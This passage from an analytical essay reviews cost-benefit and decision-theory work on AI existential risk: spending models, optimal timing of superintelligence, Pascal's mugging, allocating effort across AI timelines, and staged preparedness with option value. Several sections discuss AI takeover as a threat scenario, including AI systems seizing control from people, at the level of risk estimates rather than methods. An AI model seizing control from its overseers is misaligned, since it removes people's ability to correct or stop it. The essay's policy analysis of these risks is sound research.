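William Nordhaus, another climate economist, agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters, but concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under special conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. These conditions concern both the structure of the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk (Nordhaus 2010). In the example, if θ were 0.5 instead of 2, an extra pound would become only about three times as valuable from one row to the next, while the disaster would become ten times less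 likely, so the fat-tail total would be finite. The theorem also requires that consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero, with no limit on how bad that would be.

Capping the loss therefore removes the infinity. The fat-tail total is 1,110 if consumption can't fall below a thousandth of its present level, and 1,111,110 if it can fall to a millionth. Weitzman expected this response and argued that an arbitrary cap doesn't solve the problem, because the answer then depends on the cap. Both economists seem right. The theorem doesn't show that society should spend without limit, but a planner who reports a finite answer should explain what makes it finite. For human extinction, some evidence supports a cap, since people routinely accept small chances of death in return for money or convenience.

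### Jones's estimate for AI

American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, so they would pay about $10 to spare someone a one-in-a-million chance of death. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies the same figure to extinction. Removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, that is about $5,000 a year, or 6% of GDP. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

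Those figures are for removing the whole risk, which spending may not achieve. Jones adds effectiveness with a short formula, in which s is the share of GDP to spend:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

He suggests that spending 1% more might reduce the risk by at least 0.01% of its size, which makes the effectiveness 0.01. The average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption. If the risk is 1%, multiplying the effectiveness, the risk and the value of life gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP. If the risk is ten times smaller, the answer falls to about 0.18%.

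His full model lets the effectiveness of spending change with the amount spent. It assumes that AI arrives whatever anyone does and that after ten years there is a one-time risk of extinction, which is 1% if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. People value only their own lives, not those of future generations.

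| Assumption | Best spending each year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with a 1% risk | 15.8% |
| 2% risk | 23.2% |
| 0.5% risk | 8.3% |
| 0.1% risk | 0 |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different values for the uncertain quantities, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero.

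For a 0.1% risk, the best amount to spend is zero, rather than a tenth of the baseline, because even the first dollar would not buy enough safety to be worth spending. Jones's approximate test multiplies the fraction of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, the number of years, and the value of the removable risk in years of GDP. Spending is worthwhile if the result is above 1. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and a risk one-tenth as large gives 0.3.

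But the baseline answer, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years, fails a simple cost-benefit check. It would cost about $134,000 per person. In the model, this spending reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. Even removing the entire risk would be worth only $100,000 per person, less than the programme would cost.

Jones appears to have mixed his units in the March 2025 draft. He measures the value of a life in years of consumption, but treats ten years of consumption as one unit. Correcting this divides the benefit of spending by ten, which has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The best spending at a 1% risk is then zero. The earlier answer of 8.3% now applies at a 5% risk, and the answer of 15.8% at a 10% risk. The simulations use the same model, so their average is too high as well.

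Even so, large spending is justified if one accepts the estimates of many AI researchers. In a survey that Jones cites, the median researcher put the existential risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. A planner who puts the risk at 1% can justify large spending only if it is more effective than Jones assumes. That is quite possible, because he assumes that halving the removable risk takes a country's entire output for a year. If a tenth of that output were enough, optimal spending on a 1% risk under the corrected model would be about 2% of GDP a year.

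Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner should be willing to pay at least 10% of consumption every year, indefinitely, even if the risk of catastrophe is only about 1%. Their calculation assumes that the payment guarantees a good outcome. The figure is therefore the value of complete safety, and a government would still have to find out whether any policy can achieve it.

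### Waiting to learn about irreversible harm

A government can also reduce its risk by adopting AI more slowly. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a technology that promises faster growth in many sectors but may be dangerous. Society learns about the danger over time, and some of the harm is irreversible because sectors that adopt the technology can't always go back. The best policy is usually to adopt it gradually and speed up if no disaster occurs and confidence grows.

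A smaller example shows why waiting can be worthwhile. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is too dangerous to run power stations. If it is safe, using it brings total benefits of 30, of which 3 come in the first year. If it is dangerous, it does 100 units of permanent damage. Adopting it at once has a positive expected value:

0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 4

If a year of testing would reveal whether it is safe, waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 27 = 21.6. The government gives up an expected 2.4 units of first-year benefits but avoids an expected loss of 20. An official who asked only whether adopting it was better than not adopting it would have approved it immediately.

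Faster progress can strengthen the case for waiting. Suppose faster productivity growth raises the technology's total benefits from 30 to 60 but leaves the first year's benefits at 3. If the possible damage also doubles, waiting still gives up only 2.4 units but now avoids an expected loss of 40. Acemoglu and Lensman reach the same result when damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. The result may not hold if damage doesn't grow with productivity.

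Their argument also depends on learning. If nobody tests the power-station system during the year, the government loses 2.4 units and still doesn't know whether the system is safe. Sometimes people can learn only by using a technology, which is a reason to begin where a failure would be limited and reversible. Companies may not start there on their own, because they don't pay for all the damage they cause. In the model, one rule for every sector helps but generally isn't enough, since a failure does more harm in some sectors than others.

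### Counting the deaths during a delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to having risky surgery for a fatal illness. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, so if superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, each year of delay would mean about 62 million deaths that it might have prevented.

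He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit falls to 33%.

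Waiting is a third option if safety research reduces the danger. Bostrom lets the risk start at p and fall at a continuous rate r. The annual chance of death is m₀ before the launch (about 2.5%) and m₁ after a successful one (about 0.07%). The best delay in years is then:

t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, he recommends launching at once. Suppose the risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by about two percentage points, but 2.5% of people die in the meantime. The two effects nearly cancel, and the formula gives a delay of eight months. If the risk is 50%, the same rate of progress lowers it by about five points in the first year, so a longer wait is worthwhile.

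| Risk of launching now | No safety progress | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch | Launch | Launch | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch | Launch | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch | Launch | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Launch | Wait 14.3 years | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 4.6 years |

These answers are sensitive to the discount rate. At a 3% rate, centuries of extra life are worth much less today. With a 50% risk and no safety progress, the advice changes from launching at once to never launching. If the risk instead falls by 1% a year, the best delay becomes 29 years.

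In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best strategy is generally to develop the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the actual system. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as driving work into military programmes, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy.

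A planner who cares only about catastrophe can object to some pauses too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the danger of moving to more capable AI from the danger of living with existing systems. A pause stops only the first. If existing systems add 0.1% of risk a month, a year's pause without useful research adds about 1.2% and makes later moves to more capable AI no safer. If research makes progress, the pause is worthwhile only when it prevents more risk later than it adds now.

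Bostrom's calculation allows an extinction risk of up to 97%, while the planner in Growiec and Prettner accepts an immediate, one-off extinction risk only below 0.28%. The gap comes largely from different views about what extinction destroys. Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive now, who will otherwise die within decades. If we also count future people, and assume they would enjoy 10,000 years of life for every person alive today, with or without superintelligence, the test becomes (1 − x) × 11,400 > 10,040, and the highest acceptable risk falls to about 12%. With a million years of future life per person alive today, it is about 0.14%.

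Commenting on Bostrom's paper on LessWrong, Jan Kulveit objects that even people alive today want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. Many also want their children to flourish and the world not to end. Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse the narrow view as the whole truth but thinks its implications are worth exploring. That is reasonable for a philosophy paper, but a government that adopted his table would also adopt the narrow view. Other commenters complain that he treats medical progress without superintelligence as a side case. If ordinary research could slow ageing, fewer people would die while superintelligence was delayed. Houlden makes a similar point about economic growth in an extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024). The case for accepting high risks is weaker if the economy can also grow without advanced AI.

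All these models give one planner control over the date. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models competing firms that choose between speed and safety. Once the market is large enough, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A government that calculates the best delay may therefore be unable to bring it about.

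### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

If a large enough loss can outweigh a small probability, it may seem that someone can justify anything by describing a bigger catastrophe. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name Eliezer Yudkowsky coined in 2007. In Bostrom's 2009 version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a magical reward. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will deliver is perhaps one in a quadrillion. The mugger raises the reward until its expected value exceeds the value of the wallet's contents, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

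A decision rule is fanatical if it prefers a gamble with any nonzero chance of winning to any certain benefit, provided the prize is large enough. Maximising expected value is fanatical when there is no limit on how much value an outcome can have. The dismal theorem also depends on the lack of a limit, and the simplest reply is to set one. If no reward can be worth more than a billion wallets, Pascal can refuse to give up his wallet for any reward he thinks is less likely than one in a billion. But near the limit, he must be almost indifferent between saving a large population and saving one a thousand times larger.

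Another reply is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. This stops the mugger, but the threshold is arbitrary and brings back the slicing problem from the government's worst case. Robin Hanson suggested instead that a promise should become less credible as the number of people at stake grows, because few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of trillions. If a promise ten times larger is also ten times less believable, the mugger gains nothing by raising the offer. This reply works less well against a danger supported by independent evidence than against a stranger's unsupported claim.

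Some philosophers accept fanaticism because avoiding it also has drawbacks. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas consider a series of gambles that starts with a certain prize. Suppose each step makes the prize ten times better but cuts the probability of winning by 1% of its previous value. Every step looks like an improvement, but after 2,000 steps the chance of winning anything is about two in a billion. Anyone who prefers the first gamble to the last must either reject at least one of the steps or give up consistent preferences.

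A government can plan for a risk of several per cent without settling this dispute. At $10 million per life, removing a 5% chance of death is worth $500,000 per person. A measure that reduced the risk from 5% to 4.95% would be worth $5,000 for each American, or about $1.7 trillion. That calculation leaves out future generations, and people already buy insurance against risks this small. Critics can argue that 5% is far too high or that the measure wouldn't work, but both are ordinary disagreements about evidence.

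If the risk is one in a billion, eliminating it is worth one cent per person, or about $3.4 million for the United States. To justify a large programme, a campaigner would have to count an enormous future population as well. If 10 quadrillion people might one day live, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 million lives. The campaigner can always assume a larger population, but nobody can tell from evidence whether the probability is one in a billion or one in 100 billion, or whether the programme would increase it.

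Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that democratic governments shouldn't base policy on a prominent argument for longtermism, which gives great weight to people who may live in the far future. That argument would require reducing extinction risk even if people alive today had to make extreme sacrifices. But they think standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

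Even when the overall risk is high, a single proposal may have only a tiny chance of helping. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the United States is 5%, and a new committee has one chance in 100 million of averting it. The committee then has one chance in two billion of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. If each American life is valued at $10 million, that chance is worth about $1.7 million, which might pay for a small office but not for an emergency programme.

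## Dividing effort between fast and slow scenarios

How much work a scenario deserves depends on what the work would achieve there, as well as on how likely the scenario is.

Leverage is the good that a given effort does if a particular scenario comes true. If p(s) is the probability of scenario s, and ℓ(e, s) is the leverage of effort e in that scenario, the value of the effort is:

V(e) = Σ p(s) × ℓ(e, s), summed over all scenarios s

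This is the expected-loss rule applied to one more unit of work instead of a whole plan. Suppose the government's advisers keep their original probabilities and estimate how much good a unit of work would do if officials designed it for one scenario and it was useless in the others. (The leverage figures are illustrative.)

| Scenario | Probability | Leverage of work designed for it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
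| Fast progress | 10% | 3 | 0.3 |
| Middling progress | 40% | 2 | 0.8 |
| Slow progress | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |

The next unit of work should go to the middle scenario, although slow progress is more likely and fast progress would be worse. Work on the fast scenario would need a leverage above 8 to take priority.

Leverage usually falls as work accumulates, because people do the most useful things first. If each unit of work halves the leverage of the next one in the same scenario, the best way to divide four units is to put two into middling progress and one into each of the other scenarios. So a government has a reason to spread its effort even if it isn't cautious. It also has a reason to look for measures that help in every scenario, since one that did one unit of good in each would have an expected value of 1, more than any measure specialised for one scenario.

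### The case for the next few years

Many people in AI safety think that their work has by far the most leverage in scenarios where advanced AI arrives early. Few people are preparing for those scenarios, so each extra person makes more difference. If ten people are working on a problem, an eleventh adds 10% to the effort, but if the field has grown to 1,000 people by 2035, one more adds only 0.1%.

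Early arrival also seems more dangerous, because AI systems are more likely to seize control from people if nobody has had time to learn how to prevent it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the safety community had concentrated too much on overly optimistic scenarios. He thinks it is reasonable to work on desperate scenarios because they account for much of the risk.

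Higher risk doesn't always mean higher leverage, though, since on Shlegeris's calculation extra work achieves little where failure is almost certain.

### What changes if AI arrives later

Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill challenge this case in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a Forethought research note from January 2026. They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research.

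| Full automation by the end of | Likely leader | State of the world |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | One of today's leading American companies | Much like the present, with little AI in most industries and no binding treaty. AI then improves very quickly, mainly through better software. |
| 2035 | Probably an American company or government project, but possibly China | People and institutions have had a decade to get used to AI at least as good as today's. Later progress is probably slower than in the 2027 scenario. |
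| 2045 | China or the United States, with about equal chances | AI has long been part of the economy. Progress is slower still, and people may be able to use large amounts of human-level AI labour to manage it. |

A later date gives people who want to reduce the danger more time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem. Taylor and MacAskill estimate that the effective altruism movement, which has funded much AI safety work, has grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued, it would be about two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. But governments and other philanthropists would also have had longer to notice the danger and increase their own efforts, and the best opportunities might already be gone.

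The value of preventing a takeover also depends on what would happen otherwise. Taylor and MacAskill therefore measure two kinds of impact:

- Takeover impact is the reduction in the risk of AI takeover, multiplied by the value of the future if no takeover happens.
- Trajectory impact is the improvement in that future, multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens.

Preventing a takeover achieves less if the world then falls under a permanent dictatorship than if it stays free. Comparing leverage at different dates therefore requires estimating how good the future would be in each case.

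### How much is the future worth at each date?

In an appendix, Taylor and MacAskill each estimate the chance of reaching a nearly ideal future if AI doesn't take over. They multiply four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps going well.

| Probability of success (2027 / 2035 / 2045) | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
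| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding later failures of moral reflection or bargaining | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Published product | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

By extreme concentration of power, they mean fewer than 20 people controlling nearly all the world's resources. Taylor explains most of her reasoning for the first row. In the 2027 scenario, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining an overwhelming lead, with a 22% chance that a small group then seizes control. China has a 10% chance of gaining such a lead, and she puts the chance of extreme concentration there at about 50%. The total risk is:

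0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50 ≈ 24%

That leaves the 76% in the table. By 2045 the American part of the risk falls to about two percentage points, because institutions have had time to prepare. The Chinese part rises to about 25 points, because she now gives China a 50% chance of an overwhelming lead.

Taylor and MacAskill conclude from the products that the future is worth 30–50% more if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027, and 55–90% more than if it arrives in 2045. The second range is partly due to an arithmetic error. Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, so her estimate of the difference should be about 75% instead of 93%. Recalculating MacAskill's figures as well gives a range of roughly 60–75%.

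The researchers name extreme concentration of power as the main reason a 2027 arrival makes the future worse. In both columns, however, the probability of extreme concentration changes less between 2027 and 2035 than the probabilities for good values and for moral reflection. This is partly because a milder concentration of power, in perhaps 100 people, affects the row on values. But Taylor calls her figures for values and moral reflection "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about the last row.

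Taylor and MacAskill describe their work as a rough note and say they have less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions. They first expected the future to be worth more the later AI arrived, but changed their minds, partly because they had underestimated the effect of a Chinese lead. They could have ranked 2027 highest if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on another day. They consider the main point to be the conceptual one that planners should count the value of the future as well as the reduction in risk.

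That point seems right, and it doesn't depend on their particular values. A government that gives little weight to the far future could replace "a nearly ideal future" with its citizens' welfare over the next 30 years. It would still need to ask whether preventing one disaster at a given date would leave the country exposed to another.

### Different dates for different work

Taylor and MacAskill don't recommend one date for everybody.

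| Work | Date with the highest leverage | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Direct work against takeover by experienced people who can start now | Nearer 2027 | Skilled people are scarce, and they can reduce the risk more |
| Funding for work against takeover | Nearer 2035 | Organisations need time to absorb large sums |
| Making the future better if no takeover happens | 2045, tentatively | Takeover is less likely, so the improvements are more likely to matter |

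Taylor and MacAskill estimate that experienced researchers have more leverage in 2027 only if they can reduce the risk of takeover by at least 30–50% more than they could in 2035. They find this plausible for researchers but doubt it for funders, since nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on new projects within a year or two. If AI improves more slowly, funders may also be able to pay for AI systems that can do research at a human level, which would be much easier than finding and training thousands of people.

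The recommendation for 2045 is the weakest. Safety researchers now have close ties to the leading AI companies, and they would probably have less influence over a government project or one in China. Today's models may also be unusually safe because they learn about human values from human writing, which later designs might not do. Taylor and MacAskill still think the overall risk of takeover is lower on long timelines, but they can't tell whether people would then be more or less able to improve the future than they are today.

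All these conclusions are about leverage, and probability can reverse them. Suppose a researcher could cut the risk of takeover by 2 percentage points in the 2027 scenario or by 1 point in the 2035 scenario, and the future is worth 1.4 times as much in the second. Her leverage is 2 in the 2027 scenario and 1.4 in the 2035 scenario. But if she thinks arrival in 2035 is twice as likely, weighting by probability makes the comparison 2 against 2.8, and she should prepare for 2035.

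### Who is hedging and who is betting?

Ord agrees that everyone should give early arrival more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. In his essay for Forethought, he calls this hedging and recommends that governments, universities and charities do much more of it. He worries that AI safety specialists may have gone further and started betting on early arrival, which means neglecting the possibility of late arrival. He isn't sure, because nobody can see everything the specialists are working on.

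Ord returns to the mayor and the volcano in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a podcast interview from July 2026. If the volcano might erupt within a year, the town needs an evacuation plan, because it has no time to build earthworks to divert the lava. If the eruption may be ten years away, the town should also start on the earthworks. The mayor needs both, but different people can do them. Ord wants somebody to prepare for each plausible date, with each person specialising in what they do best.

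Specialists who bet on early arrival would neglect work that takes years to pay off, such as founding a research field or rising through a government department. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. When the researcher Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance ten years ago, Ord didn't know what the term meant, but hundreds of people now work in the field.

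Planning for a late arrival also affects how people behave now. Ord advises against tailoring plans closely to today's companies and politicians, who may have lost their influence by 2035. He is less willing to compromise his values to please them, or to make claims that would discredit the field if nothing dramatic happened for ten years.

### A project that might come too late

Ord's main example is a book. He allows about five years for it to be planned, written and published, and to start influencing people. He gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving in that time. If its arrival would make the book worthless, that risk reduces the book's expected value by 20%.

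Whether a reduction of 20% matters depends on the alternative. Suppose a quick project does 1 unit of good whenever AI arrives, while the book does m units if it is in time and nothing otherwise. If q is the chance that AI arrives first, the book is better when:

(1 − q) × m > 1

The third column below gives the smallest m that makes the book worthwhile. The last column gives the same threshold, assuming the quick project does three times as much good if AI arrives early, as people who favour short timelines might expect.

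| Chance that AI arrives first | Value the book keeps | Break-even m | Break-even m if early scenarios have triple leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 20% | 5 | 13 |

Ord thinks it is fairly common for a long project to be ten times as valuable as anything a person could do quickly. Such a project would be worth starting in every case except the last, where it would need to be 13 times as valuable. He also says that work on AI safety may be more valuable now because so few people do it. If that doubles the value of the quick project, it doubles all the break-even figures too. Overall, he guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

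People may still avoid writing the book because they imagine how they would feel if it came too late. Ord imagines finishing the manuscript after three and a half years, only for transformative AI to arrive while the publisher is typesetting it. He would be dismayed, but that wouldn't show he had chosen badly, because a choice should be judged by what the person knew when making it. An author who accepts a 20% chance of failure should expect that some such choices will fail.

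The feeling is also one-sided. Someone who gives up a book and then sees ten quiet years go by has lost something too, but there is no particular day when they find out. Minimax regret counts both losses. If the book would do 3 units of good, writing it wastes 1 unit when AI comes early, and giving it up wastes 2 units when AI comes late, so the rule favours writing it.

### Work that can wait for AI

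Some preparations may be worth postponing because AI will eventually do them faster and more cheaply. The extreme version of this view is that people only need to align the first superintelligent AI, which can then solve every other problem. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept that such an AI could solve some of these problems but argue that others can't wait.

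In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into about ten years once it can do the work of human researchers. People would have to decide on new weapons, the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space in quick succession. At ten times the historical speed, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought the American government would have chosen a much riskier course if it had only had 24 hours to decide.

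Work on a danger can't wait if the danger will arrive before AI that people can trust to deal with it. For example, a hostile state might use an early system to design a biological weapon long before anyone has an aligned superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreements to share power are also urgent, because they are feasible only before the rapid growth begins. A country that is far ahead would presumably have little reason to sign. Work that depends on slow institutions also needs an early start, because a legislature still has to debate a law even if AI can draft it in minutes.

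Ord gives another example in his 80,000 Hours interview. Governments may one day want a treaty to delay superintelligence, and they will find it easier to agree on one if diplomats have already done the groundwork. Progress by then on a safer way to build AI, from researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, would also help, because governments could accept a delay without giving up the benefits altogether.

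It makes more sense to postpone problems that mainly require thought, if nobody needs the answer until capable and trustworthy AI exists. A detailed legal code for mining asteroids is probably one such problem, although MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start designing the institutions now. For the government in the worked example, AI could help check old software for weaknesses, but it couldn't make the concrete for a secure data centre set faster or persuade a rival to accept inspections.

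Postponing work also requires some preparation. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building AI tools for forecasting and negotiation in advance, and removing rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use advanced AI. Otherwise, officials may still be waiting for permission to use AI tools when they need them.

Leaving safety research for AI to do later also requires somebody to assign AI to it. In his summary of an interview with the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Rob Wiblin notes that AI companies say they will redirect AI labour to safety at the crucial time, but that none has committed to a specific share. A company in a close race would be under strong pressure to use that labour to improve its models instead. A government that postpones safety research because it expects AI to do it later is therefore relying on companies to do something they have not firmly committed to.

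### Should nearly everyone work on the next few years?

In the most popular reply to Ord's essay, Greenblatt agrees that timelines are broad but still thinks most people should focus on short ones, partly because he expects AI sooner. He gives full automation of AI research about a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. Those estimates move a five-year project from the top row of the table to the middle row, where it has to be two to four times as good as a quick one. He and Ord could therefore give the same person different advice even if they agreed on every calculation.

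Ord wrote his essay and gave his interview before METR's November findings about Anthropic, and the evidence since then has favoured Greenblatt. Anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecast may well put a five-year project in the bottom row, where even a project ten times as good as the alternative may not be worth starting.

Greenblatt also argues that it is easier to do good work for a world that resembles the present one. People can think concretely about specific measures, whereas anyone preparing for 2045 has to guess which companies, technologies and governments will matter. He expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI comes late, but work aimed at long timelines to carry over less well if AI comes early. The break-even figures already account for this difference, because they are based on the quick project keeping its full value if AI comes late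 and the book having none if it comes early.

Other readers doubted that a focus on short timelines does so little harm. One objected that companies such as Anthropic use the possibility that AI will arrive early to justify building more advanced models, which may bring the danger closer. Another thought that specialists prepare too little for early arrival, because much of their research on problems other than alignment would not be finished in time. If so, people who expect AI soon should perhaps put less effort into research and more into slowing AI down.

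Greenblatt has some sympathy for one opposing argument, that a large share of the work should go towards making the future better and that such work has more leverage on long timelines. He doesn't currently accept either claim, but says he is very uncertain. His overall view is close to that of Taylor and MacAskill, who also want experienced safety researchers to concentrate on scenarios where advanced AI arrives early. They disagree with him mainly about funders and about people who work on problems other than AI takeover.

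A few hundred specialists have a stronger case than a government for putting nearly all their effort into preparing for AI to arrive within the next few years. They are a small part of society's total effort, and other people can prepare for later dates. A government has thousands of staff. The first 50 it assigns to preparing for early arrival may do a great deal of good, because hardly anyone else in the state is working on it, but the thousandth would probably achieve more by building institutions the country will need if AI arrives in 2040.

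## Staging the plan: cheap measures now, larger ones on a trigger

A government that assigns 50 people to prepare for early arrival this year can assign more next year if the signs get worse. It can pay for the cheap preparations now, watch how AI develops, and commit to the expensive ones only when a trigger is met. This works if the government learns something useful while it waits and still has time to act on it.

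### What an open option is worth

Economists first made the formal case for waiting in work on land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper the same year, studied irreversible choices such as developing a wild valley. An owner who leaves the valley wild this year can still build there next year.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument in two periods. Let θ stand for whatever the owner doesn't yet know, B₂(0, θ) for the second-period benefit of a wild valley, and B₂(1, θ) for the second-period benefit of a developed one. An owner who learns θ before the second period can pick whichever is better. An owner who learns nothing can only pick whichever is better on average. With E for the average, weighted by probability, the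 option value is the difference between the two:

OV = E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

The option value is never negative, because an informed owner can always ignore the information and do what an uninformed one would have done. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had replaced the uncertain benefit with its average, which leaves out the option value.

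Suppose a secure data centre costs 10 units. There is a 40% chance of fast progress, in which case the centre prevents 30 units of loss, and otherwise it is useless. Building it now has an expected value of 0.4 × 30 − 10 = 2. If the government will know within a year whether progress is fast, it can wait and build only if it is, which has an expected value of 0.4 × (30 − 10) = 8. The option value of waiting is therefore 6.

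That calculation assumes that the delay does no harm. If finishing a year late reduces the benefit by c units in the fast case, waiting is worth 0.4 × (20 − c), which beats building now only when c is below 15. If a late data centre would prevent nothing, waiting is worth nothing and the government should build today.

The OECD names three conditions for this kind of value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. As in the earlier power station example, a government that waits without paying anyone to test AI systems doesn't meet the last condition.

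Irreversibility can also be a reason either to wait or to act early. A government that builds early can't recover the money it spent on concrete, and one that waits can't recover an AI system stolen in the meantime. Economists who study long-lived pollutants face the same difficulty, since cleaning equipment is a sunk cost and the pollutant stays in the environment. Option value therefore favours delaying preparation only if preparing is harder to undo than waiting, and the planner still has to work out whether it is.

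### A fourth plan for the table

Under a staged plan in the worked example, the government would pay now for an inventory of vulnerable systems, a small team that tests AI, draft laws, and options to buy sites for data centres. If a trigger condition is met, it would start the emergency programme. The table below is the original loss table with a staged plan added as the last row.

| Plan (illustrative losses) | Fast progress | Middling progress | Slow progress | Expected loss | Largest regret |
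|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 40 | 0 | 26 | 50 |
| Prepare for the middle case | 70 | 10 | 8 | 15 | 20 |
| Prepare for the fast case | 50 | 30 | 30 | 32 | 30 |
| Staged plan | 58 | 14 | 10 | 16.4 | 10 |

The staged plan loses 8 units more than the emergency programme under fast progress because its larger measures start later. Under slow progress it loses 2 units more than the middle plan, mostly on options that the government never uses.

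The staged plan isn't the best plan under fast, middling or slow progress, so a planner who considers only the best estimate would never choose it, whatever that estimate was. Minimax regret selects it by a wide margin, but maximin still selects the emergency programme, whose worst loss is 50.

For an expected-loss planner, the staged plan costs 1.4 units more than the middle plan when fast progress has a 10% chance. With middling and slow progress at odds of 4:5, it costs about 2.9 units more on average if progress isn't fast, and saves 12 if it is. The two plans break even when the chance of fast progress is:

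2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 12) ≈ 19%

If the fast-case losses are ten times larger, the staged plan saves 120 units instead of 12, and the threshold drops to about 2.4%. At a 10% chance of the fast case, its expected loss is then 68.6, against 78 for the middle plan and 77 for the emergency programme. That is more than eight units better than either of the plans the government had to choose between earlier, which were one unit apart.

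With the original losses, the emergency programme becomes a better choice than the staged plan when the chance of fast progress exceeds about 69%. With the larger stakes, that threshold falls to about 18.6%, so advisers who still put the chance at one in five should start the whole programme now. The minimax regret choice also returns to the emergency programme with the larger stakes, because the staged plan's regret under fast progress rises to 80.

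### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

The figure of 58 assumes that the trigger fires in time and that the larger measures then work. Robust Decision Making, a method from RAND, is a way to test such assumptions. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, offer it to planners who would otherwise use their models and data to describe a best-estimate future. It has four steps:

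1. Officials and analysts agree on what counts as success and propose one or more plans.
2. A computer runs each plan through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of the uncertain quantities.
3. The analysts look for what the failures have in common.
4. They revise the plan to deal with those conditions and run it again, until the officials can accept the failures that remain.

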